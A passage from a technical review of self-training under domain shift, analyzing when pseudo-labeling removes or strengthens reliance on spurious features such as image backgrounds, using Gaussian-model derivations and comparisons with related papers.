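The simulation succeeded because its noise is the same in every direction, a property the theorem doesn't use. The noise in the score then depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rescaling keeps fixed. The loss can therefore change only through $w_1\gamma$, and it falls as $w_1\gamma$ moves away from zero. Every small step turns the weight vector toward the signal from any start with an accuracy above 50%, so the simulation can't show whether a decently accurate start is necessary.

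A similar calculation, also not in the paper, covers unequal noise. The only difficult case is a negative $q$, where both weights grow before rescaling. Write $\mu=w_1\gamma$, and let $g$ be the average loss as a function of μ at the current noise level. A step of size η multiplies the weight of a spurious feature with variance $v$ by

$$1+\eta\,|g''(\mu)|\,v$$

and the signal weight by

$$1+\eta\left(\frac{|g'(\mu)|}{\mu}\gamma^2+|g''(\mu)|\,\sigma_1^2\right).$$

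$|g'(\mu)|/\mu$ is the average of $|g''|$ between 0 and μ. Since $|g''|$ decreases over that range, this average is larger than $|g''(\mu)|$. The signal weight therefore grows by the larger proportion whenever $v\le\gamma^2+\sigma_1^2$.

The accuracy condition in Theorem 3.2 is redundant. A classifier can satisfy it only if γ is at least 2.4 times $\tilde\sigma_{\max}$, which puts every spurious variance well below γ². With unlimited data and small steps, self-training then reaches the same final classifier from any initial classifier that is better than chance.

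Initial accuracy matters when a spurious feature varies more than the signal, but Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover those cases. In the running example of Garg and colleagues, with γ = 0.5 and σ_sp = 1, self-training can get stuck at a classifier that uses only the spurious coordinates, because small steps lead back to it. With weights of length 1, solving numerically for the turning point gives a required initial accuracy of about 92%, even though a perfect classifier exists. Their source-trained classifier starts at only 52%.

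### What the reviewers questioned

A reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues objected that Theorem 3.1 gives no bound on the final classifier's accuracy. The theorem also assumes only that the initial classifier is confident, although the paper calls this decent accuracy. Its assumptions concern weights, variances and unlabeled loss, and they still hold if we flip the sign of every weight. A classifier that confidently gets every target example wrong can therefore satisfy them, and self-training would remove its spurious weight but leave it just as wrong.

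Chen and colleagues prove that, with a little random noise added to the gradient steps, the signal weights converge to an approximate local minimum of the loss among classifiers with no spurious weight. But that loss also measures confidence, so if the animal photographs also fell into well-separated day and night groups, sorting them by time of day could give a low loss.

Another reviewer found it hard to tell which of the many assumptions are essential and which are technical. The calculations above answer part of this for two Gaussians. In Theorem 3.1, the loss bound on the source-trained classifier already implies the separation assumption, because self-training lowers the loss while it removes the spurious weight, and so ends at the kind of classifier that the assumption requires to exist. Example 3.2 shows that some restriction on shape is essential, but the proof doesn't show how much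 smoothness is necessary. A third reviewer noted that the experiments don't check whether the assumptions hold. With κ this small, the assumptions almost certainly fail, so the experiments test the mechanism rather than the theorem.

### Related guarantees

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, had already analyzed two Gaussian classes whose means move a little at a time. Their Theorem 4.1 guarantees that self-training reaches the best classifier for the final domain if the starting weights lie within a distance of 1/4 of the best direction for the first domain. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabeled data, equal noise in every direction, and an optimizer that finds the lowest loss in a neighborhood of the current weights. Chen and colleagues replace that optimizer with gradient descent and allow finite samples and unequal noise. Allowing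 unequal noise matters most for spurious features, because the traps described above cannot occur when noise is equal.

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, prove the accuracy bound that Theorem 3.1 lacks. They consider two classes in $d$ dimensions with the same rotationally symmetric noise, which need not be Gaussian. If the initial error is below a constant, self-training on roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabeled examples comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error. This dependence on $\varepsilon$ is consistent with the sample size of Chen and colleagues, which scales as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in terms of the spurious weight. A small spurious weight reduces accuracy in proportion to its square, so their rate corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in terms of error.

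Frei and colleagues' constant is no less strict, though. For Gaussian noise, their formula requires an initial error of at most about 0.16%. They also show that if the classes are far enough apart, a number of labeled examples proportional to $d$ is enough to reach the required initial error. Those examples have to come from the same distribution as the unlabeled data, so this doesn't help under domain shift.

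*Black-Box Assisted Regression* lists later guarantees for self-training under distribution or subpopulation shift from Cai and colleagues (2021) and Joo and Klabjan (2024). *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies a different problem, linear regression with noisy initial labels and no spurious correlation. Each round fits a new model to the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs, with fewer examples than features. The new model can capture only the part of the old one that lies in the span of its inputs, so every round loses some noise and some signal.

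In Wu and colleagues' simplest model, the signal lies along a direction in which the inputs vary especially strongly. If that variance is 25 times the variance elsewhere and there are twice as many features as examples, each round halves the variance due to the initial label noise but shrinks the signal by only about 4%. The error therefore falls at first, then rises as the loss of signal accumulates. Chen and colleagues find no such turning point, because more steps only bring the spurious weight closer to zero. They rescale the weight vector to its original length after every step, and a classifier's decisions depend only on the vector's direction, so uniform shrinkage would not change those decisions. In Wu and colleagues' model, whether a direction survives repeated fitting depends instead on how strongly the inputs vary along it, so a spurious feature that varies strongly can survive.

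## How much depends on what the spurious feature looks like in the target data?

Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that the spurious feature is Gaussian and independent of the label in the target domain. A background that is either grass or sand isn't Gaussian, and it isn't independent of the label if more cows stand on grass than on sand, as they do in most collections of photographs. Self-training behaves differently when either assumption fails.

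The Gaussian half lets unlabeled data tell the two features apart, since only the signal then forms two clumps. The loss $\exp(-|t|)$ is a convex function of $t^2$. Among all distributions of scores with the same mean square, the average loss is therefore lowest when every score lies at the same distance from zero, which is roughly what a signal with two well-separated classes produces. A score that is always +1 or −1 has a loss of 0.37, while a Gaussian score with standard deviation 1 has an average loss of 0.52. If the two features vary equally, training therefore has a reason to prefer the signal. (A wide enough Gaussian can still have the lower loss, which explains the traps described earlier.)

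The colored-digit experiments of Chen and colleagues still have this advantage. Color in the target domain follows a Gaussian distribution in the two-class task and a uniform distribution in the ten-class task, so it does not form clusters of its own.

### A spurious feature with two values

Suppose instead that the spurious feature takes only the values +δ and −δ, each half the time and independently of the label. The signal is +γ for one class and −γ for the other, and the positive weights on signal and spurious feature are $a$ and $b$. (Neither this derivation nor the one in the next subsection comes from the papers cited, but both are short enough to check by hand.)

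On half of the target photographs the two features agree and the score has size $a\gamma+b\delta$. On the other half they disagree and it has size $|a\gamma-b\delta|$. Averaging $\exp(-|t|)$ over the two halves gives

$$L=\begin{cases}e^{-a\gamma}\cosh(b\delta)&\text{if }a\gamma>b\delta,\\[2pt] e^{-b\delta}\cosh(a\gamma)&\text{if }b\delta>a\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Since cosh is smallest at zero, a gradient step in the first case raises $a$ and lowers $b$. The signal then dominates by more, so the next step does the same, and the spurious weight goes to zero. In the second case, the spurious feature dominates at the start, so each step lowers $a$ and raises $b$ until the signal weight goes to zero.

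With γ = δ = 1, a step of size 0.1 followed by rescaling changes the weights on shape and background from (0.8, 0.6), the values in the earlier table, to (0.831, 0.556). The same step with a Gaussian background of equal variance gave (0.810, 0.586), so the background weight shrinks faster when the background takes two values. But if the weights start at (0.6, 0.8), the step with the two-valued background gives (0.556, 0.831), and the shape weight shrinks just as fast.

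In this noise-free version, self-training never changes a prediction. The pseudo-labels always match the dominant feature, so target accuracy stays at 100% or 50%.

The two sets of starting weights are indistinguishable on the unlabeled photographs. Both give scores of ±1.4 and ±0.2 in equal numbers, so every statistic of the scores is the same, including the comparison of the loss with the density at the boundary. Exchanging shape and background leaves the whole set of target inputs unchanged. The photographs can be grouped by either feature, but the unlabeled data can't be used to determine which grouping matches the label. Only the source labels can determine that, through the starting weights.

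When γ and δ differ, the unlabeled data are no longer symmetric, and this can make the result worse. With weights of length 1, using only the signal gives a loss of $e^{-\gamma}$ and using only the spurious feature gives $e^{-\delta}$. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, these are 0.61 and 0.37. Both are local minima, but the lower one uses only the spurious feature, so an optimizer that searched more thoroughly would be more likely to find the wrong classifier.

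In real data, the spurious attribute can be easier to predict than the label. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) fitted linear models to numerical summaries of chest X-rays. The models predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.973 and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These results don't measure clumps directly, but they suggest that the images separate more cleanly by sex than by effusion.

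Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, also found that low entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. They ran one entropy-based method on blurred images with five random seeds. The final entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. They therefore adapt several copies of the model, push them apart during training and average their predictions, which gained between 1 and 4 percentage points on their benchmarks. The method needs no labels, but it can't resolve a tie like the one above. The copies would have to include both classifiers, and averaging their predictions would not identify the correct one.

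A version with noise shows how much the shape of the distribution matters by itself. In this version, the signal and the spurious feature have clumps at the same distance from the midpoint, with Gaussian noise of the same size around each clump. The loss is lowest when one of the weights is zero and highest when they are equal, so equal weights are the tipping point. A classifier with equal weights is right on nearly all the photographs where the features agree and on half of the others. If the clumps lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, its accuracy is about 75%, and self-training needs to start from a higher accuracy than that.

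If the background is instead a single Gaussian with the same total variance as the two clumps, any starting accuracy above 50% leads to the signal, by the calculation for unequal noise in the discussion of Theorem 3.2. A starting accuracy of 70%, for instance, is enough with the Gaussian background but too low with the two-clump background, even though their variances are equal.

### A spurious feature that still predicts the label

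The independence half of the assumption fails when the unlabeled photographs keep some of the correlation. Let the spurious feature agree with the label with probability $p$ above ½ in the target domain, and let the signal dominate, so that all the pseudo-labels are correct. The loss becomes

$$L=e^{-a\gamma}\left[p\,e^{-b\delta}+(1-p)\,e^{b\delta}\right].$$

With the signal weight held fixed, setting the derivative in $b$ to zero gives

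$$b\delta=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

as long as this is smaller than $a\gamma$. The spurious weight no longer goes to zero. Its contribution to the score settles at 0.20 for $p=0.6$, at 0.69 for $p=0.8$ and at 1.47 for $p=0.95$. Even a classifier that ignored the background at first would acquire this much reliance on it. Rescaling changes the number but not the conclusion: for γ = δ = 1, weights of length 1 and $p=0.8$, the weights settle at about (0.94, 0.33).

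Self-training has given the background exactly the weight it should have as evidence. The average exponential loss is lowest when each score equals half the log-odds of the label. If 80% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the odds that an animal on grass is a cow are four to one, and half the natural logarithm of 4 is 0.69. When a photograph is too blurred to show the animal but the background is grass, "cow" is the best answer.

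Using the background when the animal is too blurred to recognize raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy on the minority groups. Suppose 10% of the photographs in every group are completely blurred and the rest are clear. A classifier that ignores the background has to guess on the blurred ones, so its accuracy is 95% in every group. A classifier that uses the background for the blurred ones averages 98%, but its accuracy is only 90% on cows on sand and camels on grass, because it gets every blurred photograph in those groups wrong. Which classifier is better depends on whether the user cares about average or worst-group accuracy.

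The blurred photographs also bias the background's weight upward, because their pseudo-labels always agree with the background and make it look more reliable than it is. If the signal contributes 2 to the score of a clear photograph, adding 10% blurred ones raises the background's contribution from 0.69 to 1.05. That would be the correct value if the background were right 89% of the time rather than 80%. When $p=0.5$, the background carries no information about the label, but its contribution settles at 0.49 instead of zero. The complete removal in the previous subsection therefore depended on every animal being visible.

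A leftover correlation also makes initial accuracy harder to interpret. At $p=0.8$, a classifier that uses only the background starts with 80% accuracy, which looks decent, but its worst-group accuracy is zero and stays there after self-training.

One experiment by Chen and colleagues violates the independence assumption in a way that helps self-training. It uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with gender as the label and hair color as the spurious feature. The source data contain only blond men and non-blond women. The unlabeled target data keep CelebA's natural correlation, in which most blond people are women, so the source cue is wrong more often than right. In the formula, $p$ is below ½, and the spurious weight moves past zero and changes sign. Self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, but the test would have been harder if hair color had been independent of gender in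 the target data, and harder still if the correlation had kept the same direction as in the source.

### Finding both classifiers and asking which is right

If unlabeled data can reveal two ways of sorting the examples but not which one is right, a method could learn both and then ask which to use. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their network has a shared body and, by default, two output layers called heads, each trained to predict the source labels correctly. On the unlabeled target data, an extra penalty pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence by minimizing their mutual information, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other.

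Independence is a better goal than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other head on target photographs would disagree completely while using the same feature. Shape and background give independent answers on thoroughly mixed photographs, so a pair of heads in which one uses shape and the other uses background incurs no penalty.

By default, the second stage obtains labels for the 16 target examples on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets more of them right. In the noise-free example, one labeled cow on sand would be enough. Lee and colleagues also suggest replacing the target labels with a person's knowledge that the animal matters and the background doesn't, by showing the person the image regions each head relies on and letting them pick.

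Their hardest tests remove every minority example from the source data. One uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and keeps only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land in the source data. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training and 47.1% with a method designed to raise it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The two-headed network reached 82.4%.

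On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from a new hospital, it reached 90.4%, compared with 67.7% for pseudo-labeling. The comparison is loose, because Lee and colleagues took the pseudo-labeling figure from an earlier benchmark paper, and another self-training method in the same comparison reached 86.7%. So part of the gap reflects the choice of self-training method, not just the second head.

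The gain was smaller on a naturally occurring spurious feature. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors have inserted, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. On patients without a drain, AUC was 0.717 for ordinary training, 0.721 after pseudo-labeling and 0.737 with two heads. Lee and colleagues had also balanced the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain, which requires information a user may not have.

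This balancing matters because the penalty also relies on the features being independent in the target data. If the background agrees with the label 80% of the time there, a perfect shape head and a perfect background head have a mutual information of 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for identical heads. The penalty then pushes the heads away from this correct pair. This may contribute to the method's weak worst-group accuracy of 55.0% on the standard CelebA benchmark, where hair color and gender remain correlated in the target data. Lee and colleagues don't test that explanation.

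### Estimating the correlation in the target data

Sun and colleagues accept that the spurious feature may carry information and try to measure how much. They train a model on source data to predict the label and the attribute together, so for the cow-and-camel photographs it outputs four probabilities, one per group. They assume that the images within each group look the same in both domains and that only the sizes of the groups change. Adapting to the target domain then means estimating the new sizes, which takes two alternating steps:

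1. For each unlabeled target image, multiply the model's probability for each group by the ratio of the group's estimated target share to its source share, and rescale the four results to sum to 1.
2. Average these probabilities over all target images to get new estimates of the target shares.

The estimates start at the source shares, and the steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Like self-training, this procedure feeds a model's guesses back into it, but the guesses can change only the four shares. Source labels have already fixed which clumps are animals and which are backgrounds, so the procedure can't swap them. It maximizes a concave likelihood, which has a single best answer as long as the images carry enough information to separate the groups. The self-training loss above instead has two competing minima.

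The method needs attribute labels on the source data and well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. On chest X-rays, results were worse and more variable without the calibration step. When Sun and colleagues hid about 94% of the attribute labels, average accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed, but worst-group accuracy on a dataset of online comments fell from 79% to 67%.

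The method also divides by the source share of each group, so it can't handle a group that is missing from the source. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves that target predictions can still be recovered when one group is missing, if the background is known for every target image and each group looks the same in both domains. The target images with the missing group's background are then a mixture of one group seen in the source and one new group. Knowing the background breaks the symmetry, because the only way left to sort these images is by label.

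Sun and colleagues' results show both the benefits and the drawbacks of keeping a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, where the largest group makes up 73% of the source data but only 39% of the target data, their method reached an average accuracy of 95.2%, against 93.2% for ordinary training. When models were selected for worst-group accuracy, re-estimating the group shares improved accuracy on all four groups compared with the same model before adaptation.

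On CelebA, with hair color now as the label, the correlation is as strong in the target data as in the source. The same adaptation raised accuracy on the two non-blond groups to about 98% and 99%, but cut it from 84.7% to 51.3% on the group where the model was already weakest. The adapted predictions are designed for high average accuracy, and Sun and colleagues use the unadapted version when they report worst-group results.

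### What else can identify the right feature?

Newer work on identifiability (whether the available data determine the answer at all) mostly adds labeled data from more than one source domain. If grass appears with cows 95% of the time in one collection and 70% in another, the change shows that the background is unreliable. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows a limit of this approach. In a model where domains can differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features, no amount of data can identify the reliable features if that shift is the same in every domain. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) also uses several labeled sources, along with imperfect measurements of the hidden factor that differs between them.

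Once the stable features are known, pseudo-labels become much safer. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that pseudo-labels based only on stable features are enough to learn how to use the unstable ones in a new domain, provided that the two kinds are independent given the label. With the earlier numbers, if shape alone gives the right pseudo-label 90% of the time, a background that is right 80% of the time will match the pseudo-label in 74% of photographs. This understates the background's reliability, but one can correct for it if the pseudo-labels' error rate is known. Ordinary self-training uses the background to help produce the pseudo-labels and then measures the background against them, which is why its reliability appeared to be 89% rather than 80% in the earlier example.

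*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) uses unlabeled data to decide whether to keep an unstable feature. In the paper's running example, the outcome depends on one observed and one unobserved cause, and a third variable stands in for the unobserved one. Extra noise in the stand-in makes it harmful, but also raises its variance and weakens its correlation with the observed cause, and both changes can be detected without labels. The method learns from several labeled domains which of these signs mean it should drop the variable. Zuo and Wang also prove that no summary of the unlabeled data is enough when a shift in the unobserved cause and a shift in its stand-in change that data in the same way but require different choices.

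## Does the way pseudo-labels are made and refreshed change the outcome?

Starting from the same classifier, one self-training procedure can remove reliance on a spurious feature while another strengthens it. Chen and colleagues proved their theorems for a classifier that relabels the target data after every gradient step, which is equivalent to entropy minimization. Practical versions usually label the target examples once, train on those labels for many epochs (passes through the data), and then relabel. They may also drop unconfident examples, use probabilities instead of hard class labels, or keep training on the source data.

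The model of Garg and colleagues, with margin γ and spurious noise σ_sp, lets us directly compare ways of making and refreshing pseudo-labels when unlabeled data are unlimited. We track $m=\mu/\sigma$, the size of the signal's contribution to the score relative to the spurious feature's. Accuracy is Φ(m), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $m$, so $m=0$ gives 50%, the same as guessing, and $m=1$ gives 84%. The calculations below use this model but are not taken from the papers.

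### Fixed labels, fitted to convergence

Kumar and colleagues point out that when a linear classifier trains on fixed pseudo-labels without regularization (any restriction on the weights), the classifier that produced the labels is already optimal. It fits its own labels perfectly, and multiplying its weights by a large number brings the loss close to zero without changing any prediction.

When the spurious feature is Gaussian, scores fill the whole region around the decision boundary, so a classifier with any direction other than the old one gets some pseudo-labels wrong. Its loss on those examples grows with its weights. Training to convergence therefore recovers the old direction, and $m$ stays the same however many rounds follow.

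This changes if there is a gap around the boundary, because gradient descent drifts toward the direction that leaves the widest gap. On the clear cow and camel photographs, weights of (0.8, 0.6) would move to (1, 0) and weights of (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). A finite sample also leaves a small gap, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

Stopping a round before convergence also affects the outcome. If the round starts from the old weights, its first step is the same as a step of entropy minimization. The weights' direction changes at first and returns to the original only as the weights become large. Short rounds should therefore behave more like entropy minimization, whether that helps or hurts.

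Chen and colleagues tested this on the ten-class colored digits. They divided 300 epochs into 3 rounds of 100, 6 rounds of 50 or 30 rounds of 10, relabeling at the start of each round. Target accuracy rose under all three schedules, but entropy minimization reached higher accuracy in the same running time. Chen and colleagues suggest using more rounds with fewer epochs each. But the experiment compares speed on one dataset where self-training helps. If the starting classifier were bad enough for self-training to do harm, frequent relabeling might speed up the harm.

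In their four-feature simulation, 200 rounds of 50 epochs each removed the spurious features, just as entropy minimization did. This is consistent with the calculation above because they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, so the weights could not grow and the old direction was no longer optimal.

### Refitting by least squares

Least squares gives a different result because it penalizes any score that differs from the pseudo-label $s$, which is +1 or −1, even if the score is too large. The two features are uncorrelated in the target domain, so least squares sets each weight to the average product of the feature and $s$, divided by the feature's mean square.

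For the signal, the average product is $\gamma(2\Phi(m)-1)$, because the pseudo-label is right with probability Φ(m). Dividing by γ² gives the weight, and multiplying by γ gives the signal's new contribution to the score, $2\Phi(m)-1$. For the spurious feature, the average product is $2\varphi(m)\sigma_{sp}$, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Its new contribution has standard deviation $2\varphi(m)$. One round therefore changes $m$ to

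$$F(m)=\frac{2\Phi(m)-1}{2\varphi(m)} .$$

This is larger than $m$ for every positive $m$, because the difference $2\Phi(m)-1-2m\varphi(m)$ is zero at $m=0$ and has positive slope $2m^2\varphi(m)$. So the signal comes to dominate from any start that is better than chance.

Neither γ nor σ_sp appears in the formula. Under small gradient steps, a feature that varies more gains influence faster, which creates the traps described earlier. Least squares divides by the feature's mean square, which cancels this advantage. Doubling the scale of the background would halve its weight and leave its contribution to the score unchanged.

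The remaining difference is that the background follows a single Gaussian, while the signal takes only two values. The pseudo-label is ±1 however extreme the background is, so a straight line fitted to it underestimates the background's original influence. The signal's weight shrinks less because the signal has only two values. If the signal were also a single Gaussian, both weights would shrink by the same factor, and the classifier's relative reliance on them would not change. Oymak and Gulcu (2020) prove a similar result in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, showing that without a margin between the classes, self-training with unregularized least squares stops improving the classifier.

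Progress is slow near chance because each round raises a small $m$ by only about $m^3/3$. One round takes $m$ from 0.50 to 0.54, or from 1.0 to 1.41. Starting at $m=0.50$, which is 69% accuracy, seven rounds bring accuracy above 99%. The running example of Garg and colleagues starts at $m=0.056$, which is 52% accuracy, and would need about 480 rounds. Its first round would raise $m$ by 0.00006, which is less than the sampling error unless there are more than 100 million unlabeled examples.

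### Regularization can bring the trap back

Adding a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of the weight vector, changes the result of a round to

$$F(m)\cdot\frac{1+\lambda/\sigma_{sp}^2}{1+\lambda/\gamma^2}.$$

The extra factor is above 1 if the signal varies more than each spurious coordinate and below 1 if it varies less. In the running example, with γ = 0.5 and σ_sp = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.0004 is enough to reverse the outcome because $F(m)$ is only slightly larger than $m$ near chance.

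As λ grows, the direction of the weights approaches the simple average of $s$ times the input. Oymak and Gulcu study self-training with this averaging rule in a model where the noise is equal in all directions, so the separation between the classes makes the inputs vary most along the signal. They argue that ridge penalties and early stopping help self-training because both favor the directions of greatest variation. That preference helps in their model, but it favors a spurious feature when that feature varies more than the signal.

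| Update rule | Value of $m$ after a round | Initial accuracy needed in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling after every small step, weights rescaled | depends on the number of steps | about 92% |
| Fixed hard labels, no regularization, fitted to convergence | $m$ | no improvement from any start |
| Least squares, no regularization | $F(m)$ | above 50% |
| Averaging | $F(m)\,\gamma^2/\sigma_{sp}^2$ | about 97% |

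The advantage of least squares also depends on the background being Gaussian. If the background takes only two values and every animal is clear, one round of least squares removes whichever feature had less influence on the score.

### Are hard labels and regularization necessary?

Kumar and colleagues argue that self-training needs both regularization and hard labels, even with unlimited data. They study gradual shift, where the model passes through a series of unlabeled intermediate domains. Without regularization, training can return the old classifier unchanged. The same can happen with soft labels, which are the old model's probabilities, because the log-loss on a soft label is lowest when the new model predicts exactly that probability.

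The experiments used a linear classifier on artificial Gaussian data and neural networks on two image tasks: classifying digits rotated gradually up to 60 degrees, and classifying school portraits from 1905 to 1973 by gender. Regularization in the networks meant dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalization (rescaling a layer's values using the current batch).

| Final target accuracy | Gaussian | Rotated digits | Portraits |
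|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, regularization | 99.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Hard labels, no regularization | 84.6% | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| Soft labels, regularization | 90.5% | 44.1% | 80.1% |

Regularization continued to matter here as the data grew, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it matters less. In a separate test on rotated digits with 2,000 images per domain, accuracy was 93.1% with regularization and 55.7% without it. With 20,000 images per domain, the figures were 87.4% and 55.1%.

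The results are good evidence that something in training must push a model to change. They don't show that the change will make it rely more on the signal, because none of these tasks was built around a spurious feature. Batch normalization also adjusts a network to each new domain's statistics, so its benefit may not come from restricting the weights.

The case for hard labels is weaker with many rounds. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) studies two Gaussian classes with fixed labels, a ridge penalty and a fresh batch of examples in each round. It uses the replica method, a statistical physics technique that usually gives correct answers but isn't a proof. Relatively hard labels and dropping unreliable examples work best with few rounds, but soft labels and a small penalty are better with many, because many small updates extract information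 from the data with very little noise.

Takahashi's model has no spurious feature, and adding one could reverse the benefit. In the simplest version, the soft label is the old score, and the new classifier fits it by least squares with a ridge penalty. Each round then multiplies a feature's weight by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the feature's mean square. In Takahashi's model, $v$ is largest along the signal, so the signal's weight shrinks most slowly. In the running example, with λ = 0.1, a round keeps 91% of each spurious weight but only 71% of the signal weight.

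### What a confidence threshold removes

Many methods train only on pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that low-confidence labels are more often wrong. Oymak and Gulcu prove that thresholding can help in their model. It can also fix the failure in Example 3.2 of Chen and colleagues.

In the earlier version of that example, the ambiguous 1% outweighed the confident examples by about 175 to 1. Discarding every example with a score between −1 and 1 removes 95% of the ambiguous examples and lowers the ratio to about 13 to 1. Discarding those with scores between −2 and 2 removes almost all of the ambiguous examples, and the spurious weight then shrinks.

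But a photograph can get a low confidence score either because the animal is blurred or because it is clear but stands on a misleading background. A threshold can't distinguish the two cases, even though training on the clear photographs does the most to make the model ignore the background.

In the earlier example with a background weight of 1, a small change in the threshold determines whether that weight rises or falls. A clear cow scored 3 on grass and 1 on sand, while a blurred cow scored 1.2 on grass and −0.8 on sand. Together, the four photographs raised the background weight by 0.43. A threshold of 0.9 drops only the blurred cow on sand, and the weight falls by 0.02. A threshold of 1.1 also drops the clear cow on sand, and the weight rises by 0.35.

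A threshold also keeps wrong pseudo-labels when the spurious feature makes the model confident in them. If the background contributes enough to the score, a misclassified cow on sand passes any reasonable threshold. In *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, Joo and Klabjan (2024) likewise warn that even highly confident predictions can be very inaccurate under domain shift.

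More accurate pseudo-labels don't necessarily reduce reliance on the spurious feature by much. With least squares and $m=0.5$, discarding scores smaller in magnitude than one standard deviation of the background's contribution removes 62% of the examples and raises pseudo-label accuracy from 69% to 82%. But $m$ rises only to 0.58, compared with 0.54 without the threshold.

This happens because an example is more likely to pass the threshold if its background agrees with its signal, so selection makes background and true label correlated among the examples that remain. With clear photographs, weights of (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 0.5, only cows on grass and camels on sand remain. Every pseudo-label is correct, but the threshold has reproduced the source correlation. Gradient steps on these photographs would increase both weights equally, which would raise the background's share.

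*Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound with separate terms for the examples a threshold rejects and for wrong pseudo-labels among those it accepts. The paper also justifies percentile thresholds, which control the first term directly by accepting a fixed share of examples. In the cow and camel example, the term for wrong pseudo-labels would be zero, and all of the harm comes from which photographs are missing.

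### Anchoring labels to earlier predictions

Joo and Klabjan use confidence to combine predictions over time instead of discarding examples. Their method, anchored confidence, works as follows:

1. In each round, record the model's predicted class for a target example if its confidence is above a moving average of the model's confidence on all examples.
2. Add up the recorded predictions for that example over all rounds so far.
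3. Train on a mixture of the current hard pseudo-label and these accumulated votes, with a weight of 0.3 on the votes in their experiments.

Their Theorem 3.1 treats the votes as repeated measurements. If an example has received $Q$ confident predictions with an average accuracy $\bar p$ above one half, the probability that the combined vote is wrong is at most

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac Q2\left[2\bar p-1-\log(2\bar p)\right]\right).$$

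For 80% accuracy and 50 votes, the bound is about 4%. With 100 votes it is below 0.2%.

The theorem assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, but errors caused by a spurious feature are unlikely to be. A classifier that calls a cow a camel because of the sand will probably do so again in the next round, so even a hundred such votes add little information beyond the first. The accuracy requirement also applies to each example separately, so it can fail for cows on sand even if most predictions are right. In such cases, anchoring could make the mistake harder to correct.

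Anchoring did help on the shifts that Joo and Klabjan tested. It raised average accuracy from ordinary self-training's 61.6% to 63.9% on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, and from 67.8% to 71.1% on VisDA, a shift from synthetic to real images. The gains were much larger on heavily corrupted images. Under the strongest level of one type of noise, the starting model was 3.0% accurate. Ordinary self-training reduced its accuracy to 0.3%, while anchoring raised it to 22.6%.

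These benchmarks don't isolate a spurious feature, and average accuracy can hide severe failures. On VisDA, an older method that also uses past predictions averaged 71.9%, slightly higher than anchoring, but it classified only 0.43% of trucks correctly, compared with 16% for anchoring.

Other recent changes to pseudo-labels address different biases. *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) lowers the confidence of classes the model is biased toward and raises it for those it is biased against. A classifier that sorts evenly mixed photographs by background predicts "cow" and "camel" equally often, so there would be no such bias to correct. Liu and colleagues report improvements on spurious-correlation benchmarks from retraining a strong model on its most confident examples, but a separate, weaker model produces the initial pseudo-labels.

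### Keeping the source labels

Some methods add the loss on labeled source data to the loss on pseudo-labels. Chen and colleagues did this in their CelebA experiment but reported no run without the source loss, so its contribution to the gain in accuracy is unknown.

Source labels can stop a model from forgetting the task, but they also keep training it to use the spurious feature. Suppose the background takes two values, matches the label perfectly in the source domain and is uninformative in the target domain. If shape and background vary equally and the source and pseudo-label losses have equal weight, training a classifier that relies mostly on shape is equivalent to training it on photographs where the background agrees with the label 75% of the time. With the weight vector held at length 1, the classifier settles at weights of about 0.96 on shape and 0.27 on background, instead of 1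 and 0.

Training on the source labels doesn't correct a bad start either. From (0.6, 0.8), the same training settles at (0.27, 0.96), because shape and background predict the source labels equally well. Gradually lowering the weight of the source loss during training would let the background weight approach zero in the good case, but in the bad case it would let the shape weight approach zero.

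## Does pretraining on unlabeled data change the outcome?

The procedures compared so far all start from a classifier trained only on source labels. Pretraining uses the unlabeled data earlier, to learn the features. In the running example of Garg and colleagues, the calculations below show that pretraining raises the initial accuracy only from about 52% to 62%, but it also lowers the initial accuracy self-training needs to succeed from about 92% to 58%. The pretrained classifier therefore starts above the required accuracy, and self-training succeeds instead of failing.

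### How contrastive pretraining works

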